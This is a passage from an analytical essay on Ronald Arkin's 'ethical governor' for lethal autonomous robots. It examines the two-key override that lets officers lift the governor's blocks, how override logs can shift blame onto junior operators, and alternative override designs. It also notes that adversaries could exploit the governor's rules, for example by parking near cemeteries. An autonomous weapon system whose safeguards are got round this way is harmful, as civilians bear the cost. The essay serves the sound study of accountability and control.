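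If the men had gathered inside a monument important enough for the Hague Convention to cover, the law would have provided its own override, because the convention allows an exception where military necessity "imperatively requires" it. A 1999 protocol, which the United States has not joined, limits this exception to property that has become a military objective through its function, and only when there is no feasible alternative. It also normally reserves the decision for an officer commanding at least a battalion. Two people who met those conditions would be applying the law, but an operator and a lieutenant could not meet them simply by turning two keys.

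If the obstacle was the number of villagers, an override would have been unlawful whoever authorised it, but the International Criminal Court might not have been able to try it as a crime. Lawyers generally class the Afghan conflict of 2006 as non-international, because foreign forces were fighting alongside the Afghan government against insurgents. The Rome Statute makes deliberate attacks on civilians a crime in such wars, but lists clearly excessive incidental harm as a war crime only in conflicts between states.

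The governor checks its prohibitions before it estimates casualties, so the two officers would have seen the warning about the cemetery and might never have seen an estimate of how many villagers would be killed. Their acknowledgement would prove that they knew about the graves, which probably did not make the attack illegal, but it would be no evidence that they knew how many civilians were likely to die.

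## Whether the record moves blame to the operator

An operator who accepts responsibility does not, in principle, reduce anyone else's. But investigators, journalists and courts start from the evidence they have, and Arkin's procedure would produce far more evidence about the operator than about anyone else. It would also make the software look good whatever happened. If the governor blocks an attack, the advisor explains why, and the operator ticks the box, fires and kills villagers, every component will have worked as designed, and only the operator will seem to have failed. A critic could fairly call this a system for finding someone to blame, and say that the person blamed will usually be junior.

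### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can protect the machine in a similar way. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame despite having limited control over what happened, and the technology keeps its reputation.

In one of her main cases, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode an automatic safety system. In March 1979 maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water in one of the plant's cooling circuits. The reactor shut down as designed and backup pumps started, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The instruments led the operators to think there was too much water, so they switched off the pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Two weeks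 later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, and the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that the maintenance workers were trying to fix, and had kept the reactor running. A routine test two days earlier had left vital valves closed, and workers had instructions to cut corners on such tests. A person in a moral crumple zone can therefore be partly at fault. The operators did switch off the pumps, but most of the coverage presented their mistake as the whole explanation.

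A later case shows how a recording can help move blame to the operator. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A camera inside the car had filmed the safety driver glancing down into her lap, and websites and television stations played the clip repeatedly. The city's police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the victim and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. There was no footage of the engineers making that choice. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

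Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. With an override, however, the operator's tick would suggest knowledge, and Arkin's message would go to the authorities before anyone had investigated.

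Formal rules can also create a crumple zone in advance. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure in the handover counts against the pilot. A governor that displays a warning and waits for the operator to tick a box would likewise meet its specification, even if nobody could have read the warning in the time available.

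### How an override could produce one

Suppose that for three weeks the governor has blocked attacks on vehicles using a road beside a cemetery wall, because one of its rules forbids attacking any identified target near a cultural landmark. Crews have complained, but nobody has changed the rule, so the crews override it most days. One evening the robot's camera, which performs badly at dusk, picks up a group among the graves, and the perception software labels them as soldiers. A battalion officer telephones to demand that they be hit before they reach the trees, about forty seconds away. The operator ticks the box, the operator's immediate superior sends the second key, and the bomb kills a funeral party.

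The log would show that the crew had overridden the Cultural Proximity Prohibition. The design does not require it to include the complaints, the camera's performance at dusk, the telephone call or the forty seconds. Each omission protects the people who left a bad rule in place, the software supplier or the battalion officer, rather than the operator.

The operator is still to blame for something, because they saw a warning about a cemetery and went ahead. If the operator had had ten minutes, clear images and no telephone call, the idea of a crumple zone would hardly apply, because the robot would have held its fire if the operator had done nothing. The objection is therefore strongest when the operator formally had a choice but had little time or information to make it.

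Arkin and colleagues want the advisor to make clear who is responsible when the robot does wrong because somebody overrode it, and when it does wrong because of a fault in the coded rules or in how the operator or the software applied them. The funeral bombing fits both situations, since the crews had got used to overriding a rule that was too broad, but only the override triggers a message to the lawyers.

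Elish makes a general point about automated systems, and applying it to Arkin's advisor is a further step. The critics whom Arkin and colleagues answer by name, including Sparrow, Matthias and the philosopher Peter Asaro, had objected to autonomous weapons or learning machines before the 2009 paper set out the advisor's ticks and keys. Another of these critics, the social scientist Perri 6, had pointed out in 2001 how hard it would be to divide responsibility for a robot's war crimes among programmer, designer, soldier, commander and politician. Arkin and colleagues reply that if people deliberately assume responsibility, this "can at least help focus such an assignment". That is a fair description of what the advisor does, but Elish's cases suggest that it may focus responsibility on the wrong person.

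### Who else accepts responsibility

The two-key rule is the design's main protection for the operator, because a superior who turned the second key could not easily claim afterwards that the operator had acted alone. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked this protection, since no manager had to sign anything when they switched off the pumps.

But requiring a second key may not place responsibility on the person who applied the pressure. In the funeral example, the battalion officer wanted the attack but turned neither key. An officer who wants an attack without the responsibility for it can press for it by telephone and leave subordinates to turn both keys.

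The design also assigns responsibility to people far from the console, including those who write the rules and turn them into code. This is a serious answer to the charge that it places all the responsibility on the operator. But what each person has to do to accept responsibility, and when, differs a good deal.

| Person | What the 2009 design requires | When | What it leaves on record |
|---|---|---|---|
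| Operator who overrides | Tick each violated rule, send a key, confirm at the trigger | Just before the attack | A log entry and an immediate message |
| Second key-holder | Send a separate authorisation | Just before the attack | The same entry, though it need not name anyone |
| Operator who starts the mission | Tick each obligation and type a name | Before take-off | A typed name |
| Superior who screens missions | Approve them for the library | Before the operator logs on | No recorded acceptance described |
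| Author of the rules of engagement | Bear "great responsibility" | Before the mission | No recorded acceptance described |
| Translator of the rules into code | Translate diligently and bear the same responsibility | Before the mission | No recorded acceptance described |
| Developer of a constraint | Assume responsibility for its wording and ethical appropriateness | Before fielding, normally through verification and testing | No tick, name or notice described |
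| Supplier of the perception software | Nothing specific | – | – |

The same operator may sign twice, once before take-off and once at the override, while the superior who screened the mission signs nothing.

The timing also makes the operator's acceptance look more serious. The operator accepts responsibility for firing at particular people moments before they die, while a developer accepts it for a general rule, perhaps a year before anyone dies. Although the developer may have had months to think and the operator only forty seconds, an investigator reading both acceptances would probably treat the developer's as paperwork and the operator's as proof of knowledge.

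The imbalance grows with each override. If crews override the same bad formula 200 times, the log gains 200 entries about operators and none about the person who wrote the formula. A court martial can also try the operator, but ordinarily not a civilian programmer working for a contractor. Arkin and colleagues reasonably let only military personnel run the robot, because civilians have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations. But this rule means that the people who can accept responsibility at the console are also the easiest to punish.

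The same log could help operators if somebody reviewed the entries together. Suppose one rule accounts for 50 overrides and reviewers find that 45 of them were correct. The rule is then almost certainly at fault, and a commander who has seen those figures and kept it in force should have to explain why. Arkin's design does not call for this count.

### How people assign blame

Unequal records would do the most harm if people already tended to blame the nearest human. The earliest evidence comes from Arkin's own laboratory. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin report a survey from the project's first year, with 430 usable responses. They asked who would be responsible for a lethal mistake by a soldier, by a robot under a soldier's control, and by an autonomous robot. The table gives the percentage of respondents who held each party significantly or very significantly responsible.

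| Party | Soldier's mistake | Mistake by a robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 86 | 89 | Not offered |
| Higher military authorities | 71 | 68 | 77 |
| Robot designer | Not offered | 40 | 71 |
| Politicians | 44 | 48 | 58 |
| The robot itself | Not offered | 18 | 41 |

The share of respondents who blamed the designer was 31 percentage points lower when a soldier controlled the robot than when the robot was autonomous. (Moshkina and Arkin write "31% less", but the relative drop is about 44 per cent.) The share who blamed senior officers was only nine points lower.

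This is close to what happens in an override, which is supposed to turn an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier. The respondents' answers suggest that this change would take a good deal of blame off the designer even before anyone read the log.

The comparison is flawed because the question about the autonomous robot did not offer a human operator as an answer. Respondents rated each party separately, so blaming the soldier did not force them to blame the designer less, but some may have wanted a culprit for the autonomous robot's actions and blamed the designer because they had no one closer to blame. Respondents may also have been right to blame the designer less when a soldier was directing the robot, since the designer has less influence over it then. The sample was also self-selected, and 54 per cent of respondents were roboticists.

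Of the respondents with military experience, 85 per cent blamed the soldier in control, almost as many as in the whole sample. They were less likely than the whole sample to blame senior officers (60 per cent) or the designer (35 per cent). The differences are small but slightly worrying for an operator who might face a court martial made up of other service members.

Experiments on cars come closer to isolating the effect. Awad and Levine (2020) ran five studies in which people read about a pedestrian killed by a car. In the relevant cases, one driver steered while a second monitored, and either could be a human or a machine. When the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine. On a 100-point scale, the gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 11 points among 375 people who read a realistic newspaper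 report, and only 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans.

In the first study, participants gave the steering machine 68 points when a second machine monitored it, but 57 for the same mistake when a human did. In the funeral bombing, the perception software mislabelled the mourners and the operator failed to notice. The operator's presence would probably draw some blame away from the software, though the tiny gap in the national sample suggests the effect may be small. Awad and Levine worry that if juries let manufacturers off, the manufacturers will have too little reason to improve their cars. A military that blamed its operators could similarly leave a bad camera in service.

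The pattern was different when the first driver was steering safely and the second intervened wrongly. Participants then put most of the blame on the second driver, by a margin of about 64 points in the first study, and whether that driver was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. An operator who overrides a correct block is in the second driver's position and seems to deserve heavy blame, at least if they had a fair chance to get the decision right.

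Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story, in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory and its pilot commits a war crime by bombing surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was human, and others that it was an AI system. Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, and held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The average responsibility rating for the general and pilot together was about the same in both versions.

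The draft's abstract says that people partly excuse humans who work with such systems. This is true only in that the general who sent the AI received less blame than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. That general received more blame than one who sent a human.

The result also suggests a problem for Arkin's design. With a human in the cockpit, the general's rating fell, and in the United States and Germany it was no longer clearly above the midpoint of the scale. An override puts a human back in charge of the shot, so it may unintentionally shield senior commanders from some blame. The comparison is loose, however, because the pilot commits the crime alone, while an operator overriding the governor has a superior holding the second key. Other evidence about commanders is mixed. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2022) in which superiors escaped punishment more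 easily when they delegated to machines than when they delegated to people. They consider it consistent with their own findings, but it is hard to reconcile with participants blaming the general more for sending the AI.

They also draw on the philosopher John Danaher, who argues that people want to punish someone for a serious harm even when nobody deserves it. The wrong person may then be blamed by accident, or somebody may deliberately shift the blame to them. A battalion officer who telephones an order but stays away from the keys would be shifting it deliberately.

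An operator who overrides a block is also rejecting a machine's advice, and people may hold that against the operator. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give standard or unusual treatment, and the decision harmed the patient. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, doctors who accepted advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, gained no such protection.

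Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, similarly describe the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable when they reject AI advice. They studied the question in legal systems where court-appointed experts determine liability. Military lawyers reviewing an override would be more like those experts than like a jury, so the American results may not apply to them.

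Holding fire is the standard course when a governor reports a cemetery, so an operator who overrides the block resembles the doctor who rejects standard advice. The operator could be blamed even if they were right about the cemetery. Suppose the cemetery on the map does not exist, the operator overrides the block for that reason, and villagers die because the perception software labelled them as soldiers. The log would show a human dismissing a machine's warning just before the deaths. The warning would seem justified in hindsight, although it was wrong and unrelated to the error that killed the villagers.

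All of these studies varied the story rather than the record. A direct test would describe the same attack, such as the funeral bombing, to two groups, giving one only the override entry and the other the full history, including the complaints and the telephone call. The difference in how much the two groups blamed the operator, the battalion officer and whoever wrote the rule would measure the effect of unequal logging. Military lawyers would be better participants than the public because they would receive Arkin's message.

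### When a record makes blame clearer

A piece of evidence helps an investigator decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose the question is whether the operator was under pressure or misled, or was free and well informed:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | pressured or misled) / P(evidence | free and informed)

The robot cannot fire on a blocked target until the operator ticks the box, so the tick will be there whether or not the operator was pressured, and it doesn't change the odds of pressure. Suppose, though, that a superior's order comes before 60 per cent of pressured overrides and only 10 per cent of free ones (both figures are invented). If the log shows such an order, even odds become 6 to 1 in favour of pressure. If the log would have captured an order and shows none, the odds fall to 4 to 9. Superiors therefore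 benefit from this kind of logging too, because the absence of an order in the log protects them from operators who falsely claim to have been following one.

A fair record would have to show whether the operator could realistically have refused. Under Arkin's design, a request produces no message if the operator or the superior turns it down, yet refusals would help reviewers judge this. If one operator agreed to all 30 overrides a superior requested, while other operators refused a third of that superior's requests, reviewers might suspect that the first operator was too compliant. If nobody refused that superior, or if those who did soon lost their posts, reviewers should look at the superior.

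The log would also have to record when the request reached each person, to show whether anyone was responsible for a short deadline. Sometimes nobody is, because the target is moving. But if a commander held a request for ten minutes and passed it on with forty seconds left, the commander used up the operator's time.

The operator also needs to know what others in the system already know. If engineers have found that the camera mislabels people at dusk, the override screen should display a warning whenever the light is poor. An operator who fires after reading it deserves more of the blame, and the engineers who supplied it deserve less. If the engineers never passed on their finding, the operator's tick records acceptance of a risk the operator had not heard about.

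Symmetrical logging would show everyone's part in an override. When the operator lifts a rule, the software could attach to the record the names of the people who wrote, translated and approved the rule, along with its test results, the number of earlier overrides and any complaints about it. The log would still miss telephone calls unless the military recorded the line. But developers who expect to be named in records of civilian deaths may write broader prohibitions to protect themselves. The governor would then block more attacks by mistake, and operators would have to override it more often. Reviewers would therefore need to hold developers accountable for mistaken blocks as well as for bad attacks.

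None of this helps if the reviewers only have power over the operator. Someone outside the chain of command must be able to question the battalion officer, the rule's author and the software supplier, and to recommend action against them. The second key-holder should have no part in the review. The reviewers would also do well to examine everyone's conduct before announcing a finding about the operator, since Elish thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form in the first days after a publicised accident.

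Waiting is also risky, because a military could use a long inquiry to keep the facts from the public. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's managers and the federal regulator kept the extent of the damage from the public for days and weeks. One compromise would be to publish the facts of the attack quickly, including who died and that two people overrode a block, but withhold the operator's name until the reviewers have reported on everyone else.

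## Whether a governor should allow an override to fire

Arkin and colleagues justify the override with an argument from Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer asks whether a country may ever break the rules that protect civilians in order to avoid defeat, and they take from him four attitudes to the laws of war:

1. People ignore the laws when a utilitarian argument tells them to, for instance because destroying a town would shorten the war and save more lives than it cost.
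2. People let the laws erode slowly because their cause seems so urgent. They claim more and more rights for their own side and allow the enemy fewer.
3. People obey the laws whatever the consequences.
4. People obey the laws until a catastrophe is imminent, and only then override them.

Walzer defends overriding the rules of war only when catastrophe is imminent. He objects to the utilitarian view because it lets a calculation remove any protection civilians have. He also objects to letting the rules erode gradually for a just cause, because nearly every army believes its cause is just. He has more respect for strict obedience to the rules, but he does not think a government may stand by while an enemy destroys its people.

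Arkin's group divides these attitudes between the robot and its commanders. The robot always obeys, and only humans may invoke the exception. Perri 6 had assumed that military robots would set aside their rules of engagement in certain emergencies, but Arkin and colleagues reply that they do not trust a machine to do this. Letting it do so would also reopen the question of who was responsible.

Walzer thinks people keep their rights even in an emergency. Those rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden", so a leader who overrides them does wrong, even with no acceptable alternative, and must bear the guilt. This explains why Arkin's design requires people to accept responsibility instead of merely giving a password, so that they acknowledge a wrong as they commit it.

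### Whether the exception fits a single attack

Walzer's main example is Britain's decision in 1940 to bomb German cities. He requires the danger to be both close and of an extraordinary kind, and thinks a Nazi victory qualified. While Britain stood nearly alone and had no other way to strike at Germany, its leaders could perhaps justify killing civilians. That justification no longer held once the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war. Most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after that, and Walzer condemns those later attacks.

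A government made that decision and had months to reconsider it. An operator and an immediate superior looking at one group of fighters are in no position to judge whether their country is about to fall. Walzer also doesn't extend the exception to soldiers who are merely in danger themselves, because he doesn't think individuals may kill innocent people to save their own lives. Even a platoon about to be overrun doesn't qualify, because it is not a political community facing destruction. The fighters in the cemetery threatened troops in southern Afghanistan but did not threaten the survival of the United States.

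A government that did face such a danger would hardly need the override. If it decided to attack cities, it would issue new rules to the whole force rather than ask two people at each console to authorize an override.

Suppose an enemy crew is about to launch a nuclear missile from the courtyard of a hospital. The law might well allow an attack to stop them. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to fight, normally after a warning, and the threat from the missile would justify a great deal of incidental harm. The prototype would still block the attack if a prohibition on attacking near hospitals applied. The commanders would then need the override because the code was cruder than the law, and using it would not break the law.

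Walzer's argument therefore supports allowing overrides far less often than the design by Arkin's group does. If crews lifted legal prohibitions every month, their army would be allowing the slow erosion that Walzer rejects, no matter how carefully each crew accepted responsibility.

### Mistaken blocks

A more ordinary reason to allow an override is that the governor may be wrong, particularly where programmers have had to turn law into code. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out that programmers can implement a general ethical guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation, and cannot provide for every meaning an abstract term may have in context.

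Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, ask whether the rule on collateral damage lets an attacker kill one high-ranking combatant if the attack also kills five civilians or does $10 million in unnecessary damage. A robot may need exact numbers to apply the rule, and nobody has agreed on any. Whatever numbers the planners choose, the governor will sometimes block an attack that a careful lawyer would allow.

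Another example comes from the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which allowed soldiers to use minimum force against someone about to endanger life if there was no other way to prevent it. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, cites Matthias's objection that following this rule takes a good deal of interpretation and an understanding of people's intentions. A programmer might reduce the rule to a formula about a person aiming a weapon. The governor would then block an attack on a man about to detonate a bomb by telephone.

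An enemy who understood the governor could also exploit it. Under the prototype's cultural rule, for example, rocket crews could prevent a strike by parking beside a cemetery wall. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* warns that adversaries might use camouflage to protect artillery from robots that can refuse to fire. It also warns that a robot may miss the context that makes a questionable order legal.

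Mistaken blocks can lead to deaths, for example if a mortar crew is shelling a village and the governor blocks an attack on the crew because the robot's map wrongly shows a shrine in front of them. But an override to fire doesn't prevent the mistaken attacks that the same faults cause. A man carrying a harmless tube would satisfy the formula about aiming a weapon, and the governor would allow the attack without requiring anyone's approval.

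### Arkin's own reservation

Arkin and colleagues designed the override, but they call it "generally not recommended" and say that it "may be wise to omit it entirely", so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. They say that without the override, the robot could err only by failing to fire.

This last claim is too strong. A robot without an override can still bomb villagers if its perception software labels them as soldiers. Leaving out the override prevents only the unlawful attacks that people would have ordered after the governor blocked them. That is still a considerable benefit, because in those cases people would have been warned and gone ahead anyway.

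The override is also hard to reconcile with another of the group's positions. Arkin and colleagues ask whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes", as did 59 per cent of the people they surveyed. The group quotes the military principle that members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders. A soldier's duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order doesn't lapse when a second officer signs it, but a robot with an override refuses only until two people insist.

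An unlawful order remains unlawful after an override, even if, as Arkin's group could argue, the overridden robot has become a tool and tools have no duty to refuse. The robot then carries out an order that it alone had refused.

On the other side, Lin and colleagues argue that if the military lets robots refuse orders, human soldiers may come to feel entitled to refuse in more situations, and that somebody has to answer for the consequences of a refusal. These concerns would matter most when a block was mistaken or came from an order rather than the law. A military that wants its soldiers to refuse unlawful orders should not object if a robot's refusal of such orders encourages them to do the same.

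### Objections to the override

Matthias's most direct objection, reported by Sharkey, is that the software should be called an ethical advisor, not an ethical governor, because the military can adjust or override it when military necessity is considered high enough.

He has a point about the name, but adjusting and overriding are different powers. An officer who rewrites the rules before a mission changes them for every target, perhaps without any record of accepting responsibility. Overriding a block has to be done openly and with a colleague. If a military removed the override but let commanders edit the rules freely, the governor would be no stricter and there would be worse evidence of who was responsible.

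*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) disputes the comparison between Arkin's ethical governor and the governor on Watt's steam engine. It concludes that effective control is impossible in Arkin's version because the robot's designer or operator has a conflict of interest that was absent from the original. An engine's owner generally wants it to stay within safe limits, while a commander wants to win and the ethical governor sometimes hinders that.

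The contrast is slightly exaggerated, since steamboat engineers sometimes held down their safety valves to go faster. But they risked being hurt themselves if the boiler burst. An officer who overrides the governor from a ground station endangers only other people, so the officer is a poor choice to control the override.

Matthias is equally suspicious of the people who write the rules. He told Reisener and Lehr (2012) in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* that a secret circle of military officials draws up the rules of engagement without democratic control. The code is secret too, even though the enemy has an interest in receiving moral treatment. He wants independent third parties to design and build the moral software and the public to be able to inspect it.

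Publishing all the rules of engagement would show an enemy where to hide. A military could still publish the prohibitions that come from international law, which are already public in written form, and let outsiders with security clearance inspect the rest. This would address some of Matthias's worries about the rules, but it would be of little use if the officers the rules were meant to restrain could override them during the mission.

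In the same interview, Matthias dismisses the human "in the loop" as a diversion, because a person in that position has no interest in contradicting a robot that is ready to shoot. By his reasoning, people who want the attack to succeed will seldom use Arkin's override to stop, but will have every reason to use the override to fire.

Lin and colleagues discuss "unauthorized overrides", in which a rogue officer takes control of a weapon or overrides its programming to do something unlawful. They compare the danger to that of nuclear weapons, and want ethical officers, sound procedures and technical safeguards against it. They see nothing unique in the problem that should hold back military robots. The two-key rule is a reasonable defence against one rogue officer, but it would not stop two officers with valid codes who agree on an unlawful attack, and their override would be fully authorised.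 The nuclear comparison is not very reassuring, because authority to use American nuclear weapons rests with the president, while Arkin's second key would ideally belong to the operator's immediate superior.

### Objections to the governor as a whole

Other critics would object just as strongly to a governor without an override. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, and it counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervisor could do very little in practice. Arkin's robot would still be in that category without the override to fire.

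Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and a prominent campaigner against robot weapons, doubts that robots can tell whom or what they are attacking. Lin and colleagues recount his example of a child who points an ice cream cone at a patrol robot, which could take it for a gun. They reply that frightened soldiers make such mistakes too, and that it may be enough for a robot to do no worse. The override hardly matters to this dispute, because a governor may never block an attack based on such a mistake, and then there would be nothing to override.

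The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people must not delegate the decision to kill to a machine. An override to fire is less objectionable by this standard than an attack the governor permits, because two people have at least considered the particular target. Asaro could accept a human decision to fire and still reject a system in which most attacks go ahead without a human decision.

Sharkey also reports Matthias's argument that the governor lacks the autonomy a moral agent needs. It follows a program and cannot question its orders, while a soldier can refuse an immoral command. Matthias reminded Reisener and Lehr of people who saved lives in the Third Reich by refusing orders, and of soldiers who would not shoot fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. A governor that nobody could override would prevent the shot, as such a refusal does, but only for wrongs that its programmers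 had foreseen. A dictatorship would not install the rule in the first place.

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* also argues that the concept confuses laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules with one another. The cemetery ban supports this criticism, because Arkin's group coded it as law although it was probably an order.

*Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* condemns research on an ethical governor as immoral and an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes the weapons seem legitimate. The override strengthens this charge, because a government could advertise a robot that obeys the laws of war without mentioning that two people can make it stop obeying them. Designing the robot without an override would make the advertisement more accurate, but it wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks nobody should build the weapon.

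### What each design would do

A military has options besides adopting Arkin's override or allowing none. It could give the second key to an outside legal authority, let people correct the governor's facts but not its rules, or limit the governor to issuing warnings. Each option has to account for cases where the governor is right to block fire and cases where it is mistaken.

| Design | After a correct legal block | After a mistaken block |
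|---|---|---|
| No override to fire | The robot holds fire | The robot misses a lawful attack |
| Two keys with a record | Two people can order an unlawful attack and may have to answer for it later | Two people can restore the attack quickly |
| Outside legal authority holds the second key | An unlawful attack also needs an outsider's consent | The outsider can recognise a formula that is too broad, but may be slow and may not know the ground |
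| Correction of facts but not rules | The robot holds fire unless somebody enters a false fact | People can correct a wrong map, but not a wrong formula |
| Warnings only | One person can fire after reading the warning | One person can fire at once |

How often people would use each option correctly matters as much as what it permits. Let p be the share of blocks that are mistaken, b the share of mistaken blocks that people override, and a the share of correct blocks that they override. If G is the good done by restoring a lawful attack and H the harm done by an unlawful one, the override does more good than harm only if

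p × b × G > (1 − p) × a × H

Suppose the governor blocks 1,000 attacks, 900 of them correctly, and that an unlawful attack does ten times as much harm as a lawful one does good. If people override 90 of the 100 mistaken blocks, they must override fewer than nine of the 900 correct ones for the override to be worthwhile. These invented figures show how accurate people would have to be when most blocks are correct. In the study of drug alerts by Nanji and colleagues, reviewers judged only about half of the overrides appropriate. At that rate, an override to fire would be worth having only if an unlawful attack did hardly more harm than a lawful one did good.

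Someone who believes in strict obedience to the law would reject this calculation because, on that view, no number of successful attacks makes up for a deliberate war crime. The formula also leaves out what the governor does when it permits an attack. It is useful mainly for getting supporters of the override to make a definite claim about the people who would use it.

A governor that only warns gives the least protection. Warnings make sense for a remotely piloted aircraft, where a person fires every shot, and Arkin and colleagues suggest that their advisor might work with such aircraft. On an autonomous robot, somebody would have to watch every attack, because a warning has no effect unless someone reads it in time.

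An outside legal authority can better deal with a bad formula, such as the one that protects a road beside a cemetery. But American military lawyers normally advise commanders, who then decide. A lawyer with a key would have a veto, which many commanders would resist. The lawyer would probably face pressure to use the veto sparingly.

Letting officers correct the governor's facts but not its rules comes closest to separating the good uses of an override from the bad ones. If the governor mistook a walled field for a cemetery, an officer who knew this could say so, and the governor would run its checks again. To get permission to fire on a real cemetery, the officer would have to lie. Investigators could compare that specific claim with the images, and American military law makes a false official statement a separate offence.

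Some facts should be easier to correct than others. A cemetery's location is fixed and can be confirmed with other maps and images. Changing a person's label from "civilian" to "combatant" is also a factual correction, but a mistake or a lie there would remove the protection that matters most. The design could let two people at the console correct the map but require independent evidence to change anybody's status. It could also prevent anyone from erasing a surrender that the robot had recognised.

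This design still needs a way for the officer who issued the rules of engagement to grant an exception when those rules block a shot, as with any other order. The design also leaves bad formulas in place until someone repairs them between missions, and troops could die in the meantime. A military that found this unacceptable could add an outside lawyer for those cases alone. Even so, the design seems preferable to Arkin's, because it doesn't let anyone break the law by ticking a box.

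### Other weapons within reach

If the governor blocks the robot from firing into a cemetery, the commander may still be able to call for artillery or a crewed aircraft, neither of which has a governor. A ban on overrides therefore limits what one robot does but can't prevent a determined officer from ordering an unlawful attack by other means.

This weakens the case both for and against the override. An attack that the governor mistakenly blocks may still take place a few minutes later by other means. If the substitute is less accurate, a strict governor on the most precise weapon might lead to more civilian deaths. But if the substitute is a crewed aircraft, its pilot can look at the graves and refuse to attack.

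Sometimes the robot is the only weapon in range. An army that relied mostly on robots would be in this position all the time. Mistaken blocks would then do it much more harm, and the override would become more valuable and more dangerous.

### Fielded weapons and Arkin's later work

Nobody appears to have fielded a weapon with this kind of override, although militaries keep much of their software secret. Arkin told Communications of the ACM only that the Defense Department kept talking to him, which he took as a sign that it might be interested in more research. He later told Robohub that his group was using an "intervening Ethical Governor" for health care.

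Fielded equipment has an older, simpler kind of override called a battle short, a switch that bypasses safety interlocks so that a machine keeps running in combat when it would otherwise shut down, for example because it is overheating. A crew may sensibly risk a burnt-out radar, or even injury to themselves, to keep fighting. But the governor's prohibitions protect people outside the crew, who have no say in whether the crew overrides them.

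Arkin has since returned to weapons with a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which proposes the readiness score for autonomous weapons, is undated but probably from 2025. Its latest dated reference is to a meeting in May 2024, and its contract number suggests an award in the US fiscal year 2025. Two of its four authors work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

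Arkin and colleagues build the score from a chain of claims, starting with the claim that the weapon acts ethically. They break this down into the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI, and then into smaller claims until they reach claims that evidence can support directly. They rate the mission's difficulty and the weapon's capability before any simulation starts, and then score the weapon's behaviour in the simulations.

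The paper describes no override. It is a short outline, so the omission does not prove that Arkin has abandoned the idea, but it matters for the score. If testers rate a robot with all its prohibitions in force, a commander can learn little from the rating about how the robot will behave after two people have lifted one. A fair test of a weapon with an override would have to include the people who hold the keys, under realistic time pressure, and some cases in which the governor wrongly blocks fire.

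The score rewards restraint beyond what the law requires, which could include declining a lawful attack because it would be dishonourable or because the deaths would turn the population against the attacker after the war. The Americans may have spared the men in the cemetery for a reason of this sort. If a governor blocked a lawful attack on these grounds, a commander who overrode it would violate no law and would need no exception for catastrophes. The officer responsible for the policy could decide whether to allow such overrides as an ordinary question of command, without asking anyone to confess to a war crime.
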